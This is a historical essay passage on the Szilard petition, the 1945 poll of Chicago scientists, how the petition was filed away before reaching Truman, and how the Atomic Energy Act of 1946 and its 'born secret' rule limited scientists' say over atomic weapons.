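In June, the members of the Scientific Panel had claimed no right to decide, but they had given advice. Teller went further, writing that the "accident" of having built the bomb should not give scientists even a voice in its use. Of the three kinds of say, his position left them only exit, and he himself stayed on the project.

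Teller later gave a different account. In an interview quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he said Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller said he was ashamed of having given in. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Martian Perspectives* (2012), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, contrasts the letter with Teller's occasional claims to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. Gest also cites Martin Sherwin's finding that Teller and Oppenheimer may never have disagreed about the petition. Oppenheimer may well have influenced Teller, but the reasons in the letter are detailed and personal, and they do not read as if he gave in against his will.

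Gest found that Oppenheimer dissuaded Teller from circulating the petition, but found no ruling that banned it, though some writers say Oppenheimer issued one. With Teller unwilling, Oppenheimer may not have needed a ban. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but believed the military had made up its mind long before.

### The poll of 150 scientists

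While Szilard was revising his petition, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, to find out what the rest of the laboratory thought. Some accounts say Groves ordered the poll. He may have been behind it, but Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, cites only a letter from Compton.

Daniels took extracts from that letter to eight section chiefs, who showed the questions to members of their groups one at a time. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*, members chose which of five procedures came closest to their own view of how to use "any new weapons that may develop" against Japan. Each person put the number of his or her choice in an envelope.

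| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way that is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt Japanese surrender at the least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a renewed opportunity to surrender before "full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an "experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
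| 4. Make no military use of the weapons, but demonstrate their effectiveness publicly by experiment | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep all development of the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

About two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections Daniels polled took part. He left out the Patent Division and the Argonne Laboratory, the Met Lab's site outside the city.

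The poll probably took place on Thursday 12 July 1945. If so, the voters did not yet know that the bomb worked, because the New Mexico test was on 16 July. The online transcript of his memorandum dates the poll to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) puts the poll before the test, so "18" is probably a copying error for "12".

People have since drawn at least four different majorities from these ballots. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, added options 1 and 2 and concluded that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". In 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* added options 2 and 3 and found 72 per cent for a demonstration in Japan or the United States before combat use. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, reports that over 80 per cent wanted a demonstration,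 the sum of options 2, 3 and 4. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* says someone manipulated the figures to show 87 per cent for some kind of military use, but 87 per cent is the correct total for options 1, 2 and 3, all of which allowed full use in the end.

All four majorities include the 69 people who chose a "military demonstration in Japan". The others were split, with 15 per cent of all those polled wanting the most effective attack and 39 per cent wanting either no attack or none before a demonstration in America.

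It is hard to be sure what the 69 meant by a "military" demonstration. Option 3 offered an "experimental" one, so they presumably meant dropping the bomb on a real target, perhaps a base or a fleet. But they also wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before "full use", which suggests that they expected the first bomb to do less than destroy a city. An official could stretch "military demonstration" to cover Hiroshima, since Truman renewed the demand for surrender after the attack. However, the strike order provided for further bombs as soon as they were ready, whether or not Japan had replied.

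Compton sent the results to Nichols on 24 July. He reported that the military demonstration, which had in fact won the most votes, was the strongly favoured procedure and his own preference too. Five weeks earlier he had joined the Panel in seeing no acceptable alternative to direct military use, so he probably took "military demonstration" to mean an attack. Kirstein says in *False Dissenters* (American Diplomacy, 2001) that Compton added "highly-opinionated summaries" to the Chicago and Oak Ridge papers before forwarding them.

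The next day Nichols told Groves that the papers "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon", and cited the 15 and 46 per cent as evidence. The figures did not justify his conclusion, because the 46 per cent had made a pause for a renewed offer a condition of full use, and the plans included no such pause.

The poll could not have measured Szilard's support, because none of its five options mentioned surrender terms. Someone who signed the 17 July version of the petition could consistently have chosen any of the first four, as long as Truman published the terms first.

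### From Chicago to a file in Washington

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the President. His colleagues pressed him to use official channels, Groves insisted on it, and Szilard reluctantly agreed. He put the petition in an envelope addressed to Truman and asked that nobody open it except the person authorised to open the President's mail.

Gest traced its route from Harrison-Bundy File 76 in the National Archives, named after two of Stimson's assistants.

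- 19 July: Szilard gives the petition to Compton in Chicago.
- 24 July: Compton sends it to Nichols, with the results of the poll.
- 25 July: Nichols sends the papers on to Groves.
- 1 August: Groves's office delivers them to Stimson's office, where George Harrison puts them in the secret file.

Nichols, who did not want Truman to change his mind, had recommended forwarding the papers to him "with the proper comments". He thought this would make it easier to "control the individual activities" of scientists with political ideas and to keep them within proper channels, since they would be less likely to look for another route if they believed the official one worked.

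In a memorandum of May 1946, Captain Gordon Arneson explained why the papers went no further. He wrote that the "proper authorities" had already settled the question of use and that the scientists had been able to give their views through the Scientific Panel. Forwarding the papers would therefore serve "no useful purpose", particularly since the President was abroad. Arneson described the petition as urging that the bomb "not be used in the present war", leaving out its condition about surrender terms. Harrison had similarly left out the Franck Report's conditions in June 1945.

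The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that Stimson was still in Europe on 1 August. Gest says the same in one part of his memoir, but in another he says that Stimson returned from Potsdam on 30 July. The 30 July date is probably right, since Arneson gave only Truman's absence, not Stimson's, as a reason. Stimson could therefore have read the petition the day it arrived, but there is no sign that he did.

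We know from these records that thirteen days passed, that Groves's office had the papers for up to a week of that time, and that Stimson's staff decided not to forward them. That Groves deliberately held them until it was too late is an inference. He disliked Szilard, he had a strong interest in preventing any interference with the bombing, and the papers only had to cross Washington, which did not take a week. But Compton kept the petition for five days without anyone accusing him of suppressing it, and Groves could have had more urgent things to do in the last week of July. His motive isn't needed to explain why Truman did not see the petition, because the officials who finally stopped it worked for Stimson.

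Szilard came to see sending the petition through official channels as his mistake. In "My Trial as a War Criminal", a short story he wrote after the war, the Russians occupy New York and put him on trial for his part in the bomb. He offers the petition in his defence. The prosecutor moves to strike it from the record because Szilard did not send it directly to the President, and says he should have known better than to agree to the official route.

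### If Truman had read it in time

The petition Szilard handed over on 19 July could have reached Truman before the strike order was issued on the 25th. Groves's report on the New Mexico test, written on 18 July, reached Stimson at Potsdam by courier on the 21st. Once the order was issued, Truman would have had to reverse it instead of withholding it.

Even so, Stimson's staff had reasons for filing the petition away that did not depend on the date. They would have considered the question settled on 20 July as well, and Truman was already abroad by then. To reach him, the petition needed both a quick courier and someone in Stimson's office who wanted him to see it. Byrnes, who had turned Szilard away in May and was now Secretary of State, was also at Potsdam.

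Truman's diary gives a little more reason to think the petition could have influenced him. He wrote on 25 July that he had told Stimson to use the weapon against military objectives and "not women and children". He wrote that the target would be "a purely military one" and that Japan would be warned and asked to surrender, though he was sure it would refuse. Either he misunderstood what the Army was about to do or he was reassuring himself. Szilard had written plainly in the 3 July version of the petition that atomic bombs were a means of annihilating cities. That sentence might have led Truman to ask about the target, but it was no longer in the version that went to Washington.

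Truman responded to such facts when he learned them. On 10 August, after the first reports from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman disliked the thought of killing so many children. A question about the target in July might have led to a different aiming point or a pause after the first bomb. Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, says he saw the petition only as an attempt to influence the choice of targets.

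The case that the petition would have stopped the bombing is much weaker. Gest quotes Truman at a later press conference calling the bomb "nothing else but an artillery weapon" and saying its use was not a decision anyone had to worry about. Truman also told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and concluded it would not be enough. He made both remarks after the war, when he had reason to defend his decision.

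Better evidence comes from a letter that Bush and Conant sent to Stimson in September 1944, which Knebel and Bailey describe in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a magazine article based on the project's files. Bush and Conant urged a demonstration, over enemy territory or in the United States, before any direct military use. They belonged to the Top Policy Group and had ten months to change the plan. If they could not change it, seventy people in Chicago were unlikely to do so in three weeks.

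Knebel and Bailey found no document recording a positive decision by Truman to drop the bomb. They quote Groves's remark that the President was "like a little boy on a toboggan", who could have said no but never had an opportunity to say yes. The remark also fits Szilard's position, since he had to persuade a President he could not reach to stop a plan already under way. Szilard said in 1960 that he had not expected the petition to change events.

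At least one private protest apparently did reach Truman. O. C. Brewster, a New Yorker who worked on the production of bomb materials, wrote to him, "This thing must not be permitted to exist on earth." The letter had no more effect than the petition did.

### The cost of signing

Security agents had long been watching Szilard. His biographer William Lanouette describes the FBI's interest in him in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014), and according to Mitchell's *On July 4, 1945*, the Bureau was already following him on the day he wrote to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Groves wrote to London for evidence against him on the same day. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History treats that letter as part of an effort to punish Szilard after the bombing, but the correspondence between Groves and Lindemann is dated a month before Hiroshima. Groves was therefore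 seeking evidence before the petition had failed, and he may not have been reacting to the petition at all, since he had distrusted Szilard for years.

Szilard had told his colleagues that they would risk only displeasure by signing. The National Archives file contains two undated lists of the Chicago signers, which Dannen thinks officials prepared in late 1945 and late 1946. Someone marked each signer "Important" or "Not Important" and, in many cases, noted when they left the project. Dannen considers it reasonable to conclude that officials used the lists for retaliation. That would explain why they were still classifying signers more than a year after the war, but the lists do not record any action against a signer.

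The museum says that few signers could go on working in the weapons industry, because many failed to get security clearance and others had moral objections. But it gives no figures, and at least one signer, the chemist Larned Asprey, later spent most of his career at Los Alamos. Accounts of why Szilard left nuclear physics conflict. EBSCO says Groves's hostility contributed to his removal and forced him out of the field into biophysics, while Gest writes that Szilard decided to make the change. Both may be true, because he had little prospect of more work on atomic energy while Groves was in charge.

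Soon after Hiroshima, Szilard told the project that he meant to make the petition public. An officer telephoned to say that Groves wanted it reclassified as "Secret", although it contained no technical information. Szilard asked for the reason in writing and received a three-page letter, itself stamped "Secret". The officer could not say what Groves was thinking, but he assumed the concern was that readers might conclude there had been dissension on the project, which might have slowed the work.

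So the public heard the government's side first. Stimson's 1947 article quoted the Scientific Panel's advice at length but did not mention the petition. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the results of the Chicago poll in 1948, but the petition stayed classified until September 1958, according to Gest. Szilard's covering letter is stamped with a Defense Department directive from that month and the date 3 November 1961. The later date may be why some writers put the release in the early 1960s.

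The papers showing what had happened to the petition took even longer to become public. According to Papers Past's *Behind the Story*, Knebel and Bailey asked to see the project's files in 1959 and were refused. They applied again after President Kennedy took office in 1961, and officials let them see a limited part of the files. Their article came out in 1963, when Szilard and Groves were still alive and still disagreed about the bomb.

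## What did the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 give the scientists, and what did it give the state?

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, required the Army to hand the bomb project over to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Scientists from the project had lobbied Congress for this for months and helped defeat a bill the War Department preferred. They got an agency with no serving officers among its heads, public money for research, and an official advisory committee. But Congress gave the President authority over the bombs, and put five people he would appoint in charge of the materials and plants.

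### The War Department's draft

On 19 July 1945, the day Szilard handed in his petition in Chicago, the Interim Committee met in Washington to review a draft law for atomic energy after the war. Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, a lawyer the War Department had consulted, had written the draft. They proposed a commission of nine members, including two Army and two Navy officers. The committee thought the members should receive a daily allowance instead of a salary, to protect the posts from political pressure. It also thought a salaried administrator should work under them. Groves wanted the administrator to be able to make individual decisions without asking the commission first.

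Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, three of the four committee members present, found a good deal wrong with the draft. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians on the commission. Royall replied that the field was mainly military and that Congress would probably act sooner if the membership reflected that. George Harrison, who chaired the meeting, thought a separate military board would protect the services well enough, provided the President could transfer the whole field to the military in a war or a threatened emergency. Conant worried about the commission's power over university research, and Compton suggested deciding which experiments to exempt by how much energy they released. Bush thought the censorship rules were too broad, and the others agreed that the country might lose its lead if scientists could publish too little.

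The scientists with the best access to government had already raised many of the complaints that their juniors would make in the autumn, but as advisers in a closed meeting. When the bill reached the House in October, Bush and Conant testified for it alongside Groves. According to Gosling, they said that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy.

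### The May-Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson. The bill would have given a commission sole custody of ores, plants, technical information and patents. In the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz explains that the administrator and his deputy would normally be civilians, but that officers could hold both posts in some circumstances. Opponents saw this as a way for the military to gain control.

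Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge had put up with military control of their research during the war but would not accept it in peacetime. They particularly disliked the penalties for breaking security. Gosling and Garisto (2021, *December 1945*) both give the prison term as ten years, but Gosling gives the fine as $100,000 and Garisto as $10,000. James Franck had warned in an April memorandum that secrecy would become intolerable if it forced scientists to choose between their oath and their conscience. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, who had worked with Fermi, told May's committee that such strict rules would keep young scientists out of the field.

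The scientists' associations at Chicago and Oak Ridge also complained that the commission would be too independent. In a petition Szilard gave to the committee, they said that neither the commission nor the administrator was responsible to "the President or any other authority", and that secrecy would make both "virtually immune from outside criticism or review". On this point the scientists wanted elected politicians to have more power and sought none for themselves.

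The Scientific Panel did not join the protest. Gosling writes that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings. Time's *International* described Oppenheimer's support as half-hearted. He told Congress that total control should not become the pattern for the future, and he called gossip among scientists "the lifeblood of physics".

### The lobby

May allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October. Szilard, Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Under pressure, May added a second day on 18 October.

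The scientists had kept fairly quiet since Hiroshima because the War Department had asked them to. Once the bill was out, scientists in Chicago telegraphed Los Alamos, and those at Oak Ridge telephoned New York. Garisto points out that the Army had made this possible by bringing scientists together in a few large laboratories. Those at Los Alamos took longest to persuade because they were loyal to Oppenheimer. On 16 October the physicist Willy Higinbotham wrote from there to Chicago that his colleagues were discussing the bill "for all we are worth" but did not agree. By the end of the month, scientists at the four main sites had decided to send representatives to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week.

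On 31 October the scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which later became the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small office and one secretary. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, found that only six of the 23 delegates who attended in November were 35 or older. She also notes that Lawrence, Oppenheimer, Conant, Arthur Compton and Fermi, who all already had influence with the government, stayed away.

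The young scientists took politicians to dinner, gave lectures and broadcasts, and wrote for newspapers and magazines. They found allies in the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. They summed up their aims in the slogan "No secret; no defense; world control!", which condensed the Franck Report's case for international control.

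In July, the signers of Szilard's petition had tried to reach the president through channels that their opponents controlled. By autumn, the scientists could talk to any senator who would see them and to the public, which admired them for building the bomb. Congress also badly wanted their expert knowledge, because its members had funded the project without knowing what it was.

Scientists were also leaving the project, but this put limited pressure on the government. Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 28 November that "we are daily losing key people", because he could not promise them anything until Congress settled a policy. He used the losses to argue for passing a law quickly. Scientists who wanted a different law could have used them as a threat, but most of those who returned to their universities that autumn were simply going home after the war.

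### Truman changes sides

Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, delayed the bill in the Senate with a procedural manoeuvre, and May's committee started rewriting it under pressure from many protests. John Snyder, one of Truman's senior officials, advised him that it did too little for peaceful research. According to Garisto, Truman had withdrawn his support by the end of November.

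Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, had meanwhile persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and make him its chairman. He hired Condon as its scientific adviser, and its members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics.

On 28 November, Groves asked McMahon's committee for a special commission, independent of every existing agency, with "complete authority" over atomic energy and only Congress and the President above it. The Army would merely assist. This sounds close to what the scientists wanted. He and the scientists already agreed that the government should control atomic energy and that the Army should not run it openly. They disagreed about whether officers could sit on the commission, how much secrecy it should impose, and who should keep the bombs.

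McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December. He proposed five full-time commissioners and included language supporting the spread of scientific information. According to Gosling, Groves objected that security was too weak, that the military had too small a place, and that civilians instead of soldiers would hold the weapons. Groves also thought that more eminent people would accept part-time posts. He was probably right, since someone like Conant could hardly have given up Harvard for a salary of $15,000. But a part-time commission would also have left more of the decisions to its administrator, as Groves had wanted in July.

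### The spy case and the amendments

In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents that exposed it. Its sources included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian side of the atomic project.

The spy news came at a bad time for the scientists, who had been telling Congress that there was no secret worth guarding. Drueding writes that their opponents now portrayed scientists who objected to stricter rules as potential spies. McMahon's first draft had separated basic science, which anyone could publish, from technical information, which the government would control. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that Congress found that line hard to draw and ended up restricting nearly all information about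 atomic energy. The spy news probably does not account for the whole change, since many members already wanted tight control and the news strengthened that wish.

The Senate also strengthened the military's position. Vandenberg proposed a Military Liaison Committee, through which the Army and Navy could follow the commission's work and object to it. Harrison had suggested something similar in July 1945 as an alternative to putting officers on the commission. The amendment reassured some of the bill's military opponents, and the Senate passed the bill on 1 June.

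The House passed the bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, but its version put a military representative on the commission. When the two chambers negotiated a final version, senators led by Vandenberg insisted on an all-civilian commission, and Time reported that the House gave way. Vandenberg helped the scientists twice, by delaying the May-Johnson bill and by keeping officers off the commission, but he also wrote the amendment that many scientists most disliked.

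### The commission

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) put five commissioners in charge. The President would appoint them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He had to give the Senate each nominee's experience and qualifications, but the law did not require any particular kind. It did not explicitly require the commissioners to be civilians, but it barred them from any other employment, which excluded both serving officers and working professors.

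Scientists as a group gained no authority from this, although an individual scientist could hold it if the President appointed him. Truman's first five commissioners were David Lilienthal, a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power and development agency); Sumner Pike, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission; William Waymack, a newspaper editor; Lewis Strauss, a banker and rear admiral in the naval reserve; and Robert Bacher, a physicist from Los Alamos. Bacher, the only scientist, had one vote in five. Later presidents appointed other scientists, including Glenn Seaborg, who had served on Franck's committee in 1945. Seaborg chaired the commission from 1961 to 1971 and had far more authority over atomic energy than anyone at the Met Lab had held, but he had it as a presidential appointee, as Bush and Conant had during the war.

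The commissioners oversaw a general manager and four divisions, for research, production, engineering and military application. Congress required a military officer to head the military application division but did not reserve a comparable post for a scientist. It also barred the research division from awarding the commission's research contracts to universities and other outside laboratories.

### Materials, plants and patents

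The commission became the owner of all existing and future plutonium and enriched uranium in the United States, and of every plant able to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone else needed its permission to hold such material. Congress told it to distribute enough for "widespread independent research", but never to give any one applicant enough for a weapon. It also had to take material back from users who broke the safety rules.

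The act's research provisions gave scientists things they had wanted since 1939, though not authority or an advisory role. The Atomic Energy Commission had to support research in private and public institutions, and it could not add secrecy clauses to research contracts beyond what the law required. A university physicist could now expect money, radioactive material and some freedom to choose problems, whereas during the war he had depended on directives from Washington.

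The ownership rules also made it harder for scientists to withhold their work. An American who left the bomb programme in 1947 could not take his skills to a competitor, as an engineer who dislikes how his company uses his designs usually can. The government owned all the production plants, and Congress had made it a crime to engage, even indirectly, in producing fissionable material abroad. Quitting therefore meant giving up that kind of work, except on the small scale the law allowed for research.

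Congress abolished the patents that had once given Szilard bargaining power. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. Existing patents of that kind lapsed, and the government owed their holders "just compensation". Inventors had to report such discoveries to the commission, usually within 60 days. If they wanted money, they applied to a Patent Compensation Board made up of the commission's own employees, and could appeal to a federal court. In July 1945 the Interim Committee had discussed only letting the commission keep patents secret or block them. A month earlier, the Scientific Panel had disclaimed any "proprietary rights" for scientists.

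### The President and the weapons

The commission could develop and build bombs only with the President's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. He also decided each year how much fissionable material it should produce. He could order it to hand weapons over to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defence required, or to let them make their own.

This provision gave scientists nothing, and even the commission could not refuse such an order. The law did not settle who could decide to use a bomb. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* stresses that the provision concerns custody, or who physically holds the weapons, although people often cite it as the legal basis for the President's power to launch them. Scientists had spent the summer of 1945 arguing about the bomb's use, but the law that the 1946 lobby won them did not deal with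 that issue.

### Two committees of advisers

Congress attached two permanent committees to the commission, one military and one scientific, and gave the military one much stronger rights.

| | Military Liaison Committee | General Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Army and Navy representatives, as many as the two departments wished | Nine civilians whom the President appointed |
| Subject | Anything the committee itself thought related to military applications | Scientific and technical matters of materials, production and research |
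| Duty to consult it | Yes, and to keep it fully informed | None |
| If the commission disagreed | The Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the matter to the President | No further step |

The soldiers on the Military Liaison Committee could not block the commission themselves, but they could get a dispute to the President by persuading one cabinet member. This gave them some authority beyond advising, though it was limited because the President's decision was final.

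The scientists on the General Advisory Committee could only advise, and *Atomic Energy Acts* notes that the commissioners did not have to follow their advice. Even so, they had a better position than any group of scientists had held in 1945. The committee was established by law, had to meet at least four times a year and chose its own chairman, whereas the Scientific Panel had existed only because Stimson wanted it.

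The General Advisory Committee chose Oppenheimer as its first chairman, and its members included Conant, Fermi and Seaborg. Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi were among the senior scientists who had stayed out of the Federation. Senior scientists received most of the access to policymakers, even though junior scientists had done most of the lobbying.

### Why civilian control was not control by scientists

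When the scientists campaigned for civilian control, they were asking for atomic energy to be run like other public business, by politicians and their appointees rather than the military. Garisto sums up their case as civilian control, less secrecy and international control of the weapons, none of which would have put physicists in charge. Szilard's earlier plan for a government corporation with "adequate representation" for scientists would have come closer, but the Federation did not campaign for anything like it.

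The scientists' campaign also obscured the fact that the May-Johnson bill had provided for civilian control too, with a commission on which civilians would normally have the majority. The two sides disagreed about how large an exception to make for the armed forces.

Congress also took a good deal of control for itself. It set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Two years later the Senate used its power over appointments. Truman complained in a statement (Truman Library, 1948) that Republican leaders had refused to consider his nominations of the sitting commissioners for full terms. Congress had instead passed a stopgap bill, which he thought left the programme under a cloud of "partisan politics".

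This arrangement can be defended on democratic grounds. In the autumn of 1945 the scientists had complained that the proposed commission would answer to nobody. The Act created one that answered to the President and Congress, so the scientists could hardly object on principle when those politicians made decisions they disliked.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb would use a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei and could be hundreds of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. The commission asked the General Advisory Committee whether to start a crash programme to build one.

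At the end of October the eight members present unanimously advised against it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought the United States should never build the weapon because it might become a tool of genocide. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi condemned it just as strongly, but wanted the government to invite other countries to join in renouncing it.

In June 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi had said they had no special competence in political, social and military problems. Four years later they made a moral judgement on a weapon as members of a committee that Congress had set up for scientific and technical questions. The members discussed technical matters, including the lack of a workable design and the plutonium production that would be lost to the project. But they didn't rest their case on these alone, so anyone who disagreed could say they had gone beyond their job.

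The commissioners, who were divided three to two against a crash programme, sent Truman their views and the committee's report in November. He consulted Lilienthal and the Secretaries of State and Defense. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead.

The decision shows how the law worked when the scientists in official positions opposed a weapon. The commission they had lobbied for also leaned toward their view but could not overrule the President, because Congress had left decisions on weapons to him. McMahon, by then chairman of the Joint Committee, had pressed hard for the bomb. So had Teller and Lawrence, which gave Truman respectable scientific support for overruling his official advisers. The objectors did get a proper hearing in 1950, unlike the signers of the Szilard petition, which Stimson's staff had filed away in 1945 before Truman could see it.

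### Oppenheimer's clearance, 1953–1954

Under the Act, the Atomic Energy Commission could give people access to secret papers only after the FBI had reported on their "character, associations, and loyalty" and the commissioners had judged them safe. Scientists needed this access to advise on atomic weapons, so the commission could end a scientist's influence by withdrawing his clearance, without having to reject his advice.

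Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant. In December 1953 the commission, now chaired by Strauss, suspended his clearance. The letter of charges came from Kenneth Nichols, who had passed the Szilard petition on to Groves in 1945 and was now the commission's general manager. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's links with Communists before and during the war, which the Army had known about when it employed him. But Nichols also charged him with opposing the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman had decided to build it.

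A three-man board heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954 and voted two to one against restoring his security clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the decision four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract ran out. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners and the author of the government's 1945 account of the Manhattan Project, dissented.

The commission's majority said it was judging Oppenheimer's character and associations, not his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. It had some evidence for that judgment, since he had admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the timing makes it hard to believe that security was the only motive. If the commissioners had only wanted to keep secrets from him, they could have stopped consulting him and let his contract expire. Whatever they intended,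 other advisers could see that opposing a weapon might later be used as a charge against them.

In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, finding that the commission had not followed its own rules.

### Had they won only the form?

Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist, went to Washington to lobby in the last days before the final vote. In The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, he called the bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" and said that it gave only the appearance of civilian control. He objected that the commission had to share its information with the military board, while the board could keep its own files closed. He was wrong, at least about the final text, which required the board to keep the commission "fully informed" of the Army's and Navy's atomic work. His claim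 that much would depend on whom the President appointed was better founded.

Louis Ridenour, a physicist and dean who had supported the McMahon bill, came to a similar view after seeing the commission at work. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, he wrote an angry letter to Lilienthal in the spring of 1948, accusing the commission of avoiding anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces". He was complaining about timid civilians, a problem that keeping officers off the commission could not have fixed.

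The scientists did, however, defeat a bill that initially had the support of the President, the War Department and several of the country's most famous physicists. The historian Donald Strickland, whom Garisto quotes, called the campaign the first large confrontation between scientists and politicians in American history. The campaign also had practical results. Under Truman, the commission kept almost all the bombs itself, because officials feared that the military might use them too soon. Groves evidently thought this arrangement mattered, since he had objected to it. But it depended on the President, and from Eisenhower's time the armed forces held nearly all the weapons.

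The claim that the scientists won the form of control but lost its substance is most accurate for secrecy. They had attacked the May-Johnson bill for threatening people with ten years in prison, but the law they helped to pass allowed the death penalty for giving away atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States. The claim is much less accurate for research, because they got the money and most of the independence they had asked for. They had no control over the use of the bomb left to lose in 1946, and neither the May-Johnson bill nor the Act offered them any. A President who wanted a hydrogen bomb in 1950 would almost certainly have got one under May-Johnson too.

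## What does "born secret" mean, and how far does it reach?

"Born secret" describes a rule of American law under which information about atomic weapons and their materials is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. No official has to classify the information, though an official can release it. The rule comes from the definition of Restricted Data in Section 10 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, although Congress never used the phrase "born secret". As written, the rule covers even a private citizen's own ideas, but the government has mostly just asked people to keep quiet. When it took a magazine to court in 1979, it dropped the case before the appeals court ruled.

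### From "dissemination" to "control"

Section 9 of Senator McMahon's first bill, "Dissemination of Information", distinguished basic science from technical information. Basic information included "all results capable of accomplishment", while the processes for achieving them counted as technical, and the new commission could restrict those under the Espionage Act of 1917. A physicist could presumably have published that plutonium undergoes fission, but perhaps not how to extract it from used reactor fuel.

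McMahon's committee abandoned this distinction in April 1946. It renamed the section, by then Section 10, "Control of Information" and deleted the declaration that free dissemination was the main principle. The members also thought the Espionage Act too weak for this purpose. Yet they admitted in their report that other nations would discover the same facts, and that secrecy would protect the country less each day.

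They replaced the old distinction with Restricted Data, a category that covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and generating power from it. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish without "adversely affecting the common defense and security".

Because of that exception, everything within the definition stays secret until the commission removes it. Ordinary classification, which rests on presidential orders, instead requires an authorised official to decide first that a piece of government information needs protection. Quist points out that the Act lets the government release Restricted Data but not designate information as such, and that the information need not belong to the government.

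The penalties depended on intent. A person who disclosed Restricted Data to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment. Someone who had "reason to believe" that the data would be used to injure the country, or to help a foreign one, risked ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government could also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happened. Congress had removed the death penalty by the time anyone tested the law against a publisher.

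### A physicist without clearance

Suppose a physicist who has never worked for the government derives a bomb design from published papers and writes it down. Under the Act, her notes are Restricted Data as soon as they exist. She has committed no offence, because the law does not forbid anyone to work out a bomb design. But Quist points out that without a clearance, a person in her position might not be allowed to keep her own notes.

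Showing the design to a colleague may be a crime, depending on what she intends or has reason to believe. If she sends it to a journal, the government can ask a judge for an injunction. She would also find it hard to learn which parts are sensitive, because an official who marked them would reveal which of her guesses were right.

The government has enforced much less than this. Up to 1980, the reported prosecutions under the disclosure section all involved espionage. In the 1970s, several undergraduates designed bombs on paper to argue for better protection of plutonium. The best known was John Aristotle Phillips, at Princeton in 1976. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his design and made it illegal to distribute. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *A tale of openness and secrecy* that all these students agreed to censor themselves. Both accounts could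 be true, because a design that was already secret by law would stay secret if its designer simply didn't share it.

### The Philadelphia Story

Nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had tried something similar in the autumn of 1945. They had worked on radar during the war and had no duty of secrecy to the Manhattan Project. The group, five faculty members and four graduate students led by the physicist William Stephens, wanted to show that any competent physicist could deduce the supposed secrets. They gave seminars on fission, plutonium chemistry, reactors and bombs, using prewar journals and Smyth's official account. Early in 1946 they sent the results to the publisher McGraw-Hill as a book, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*.

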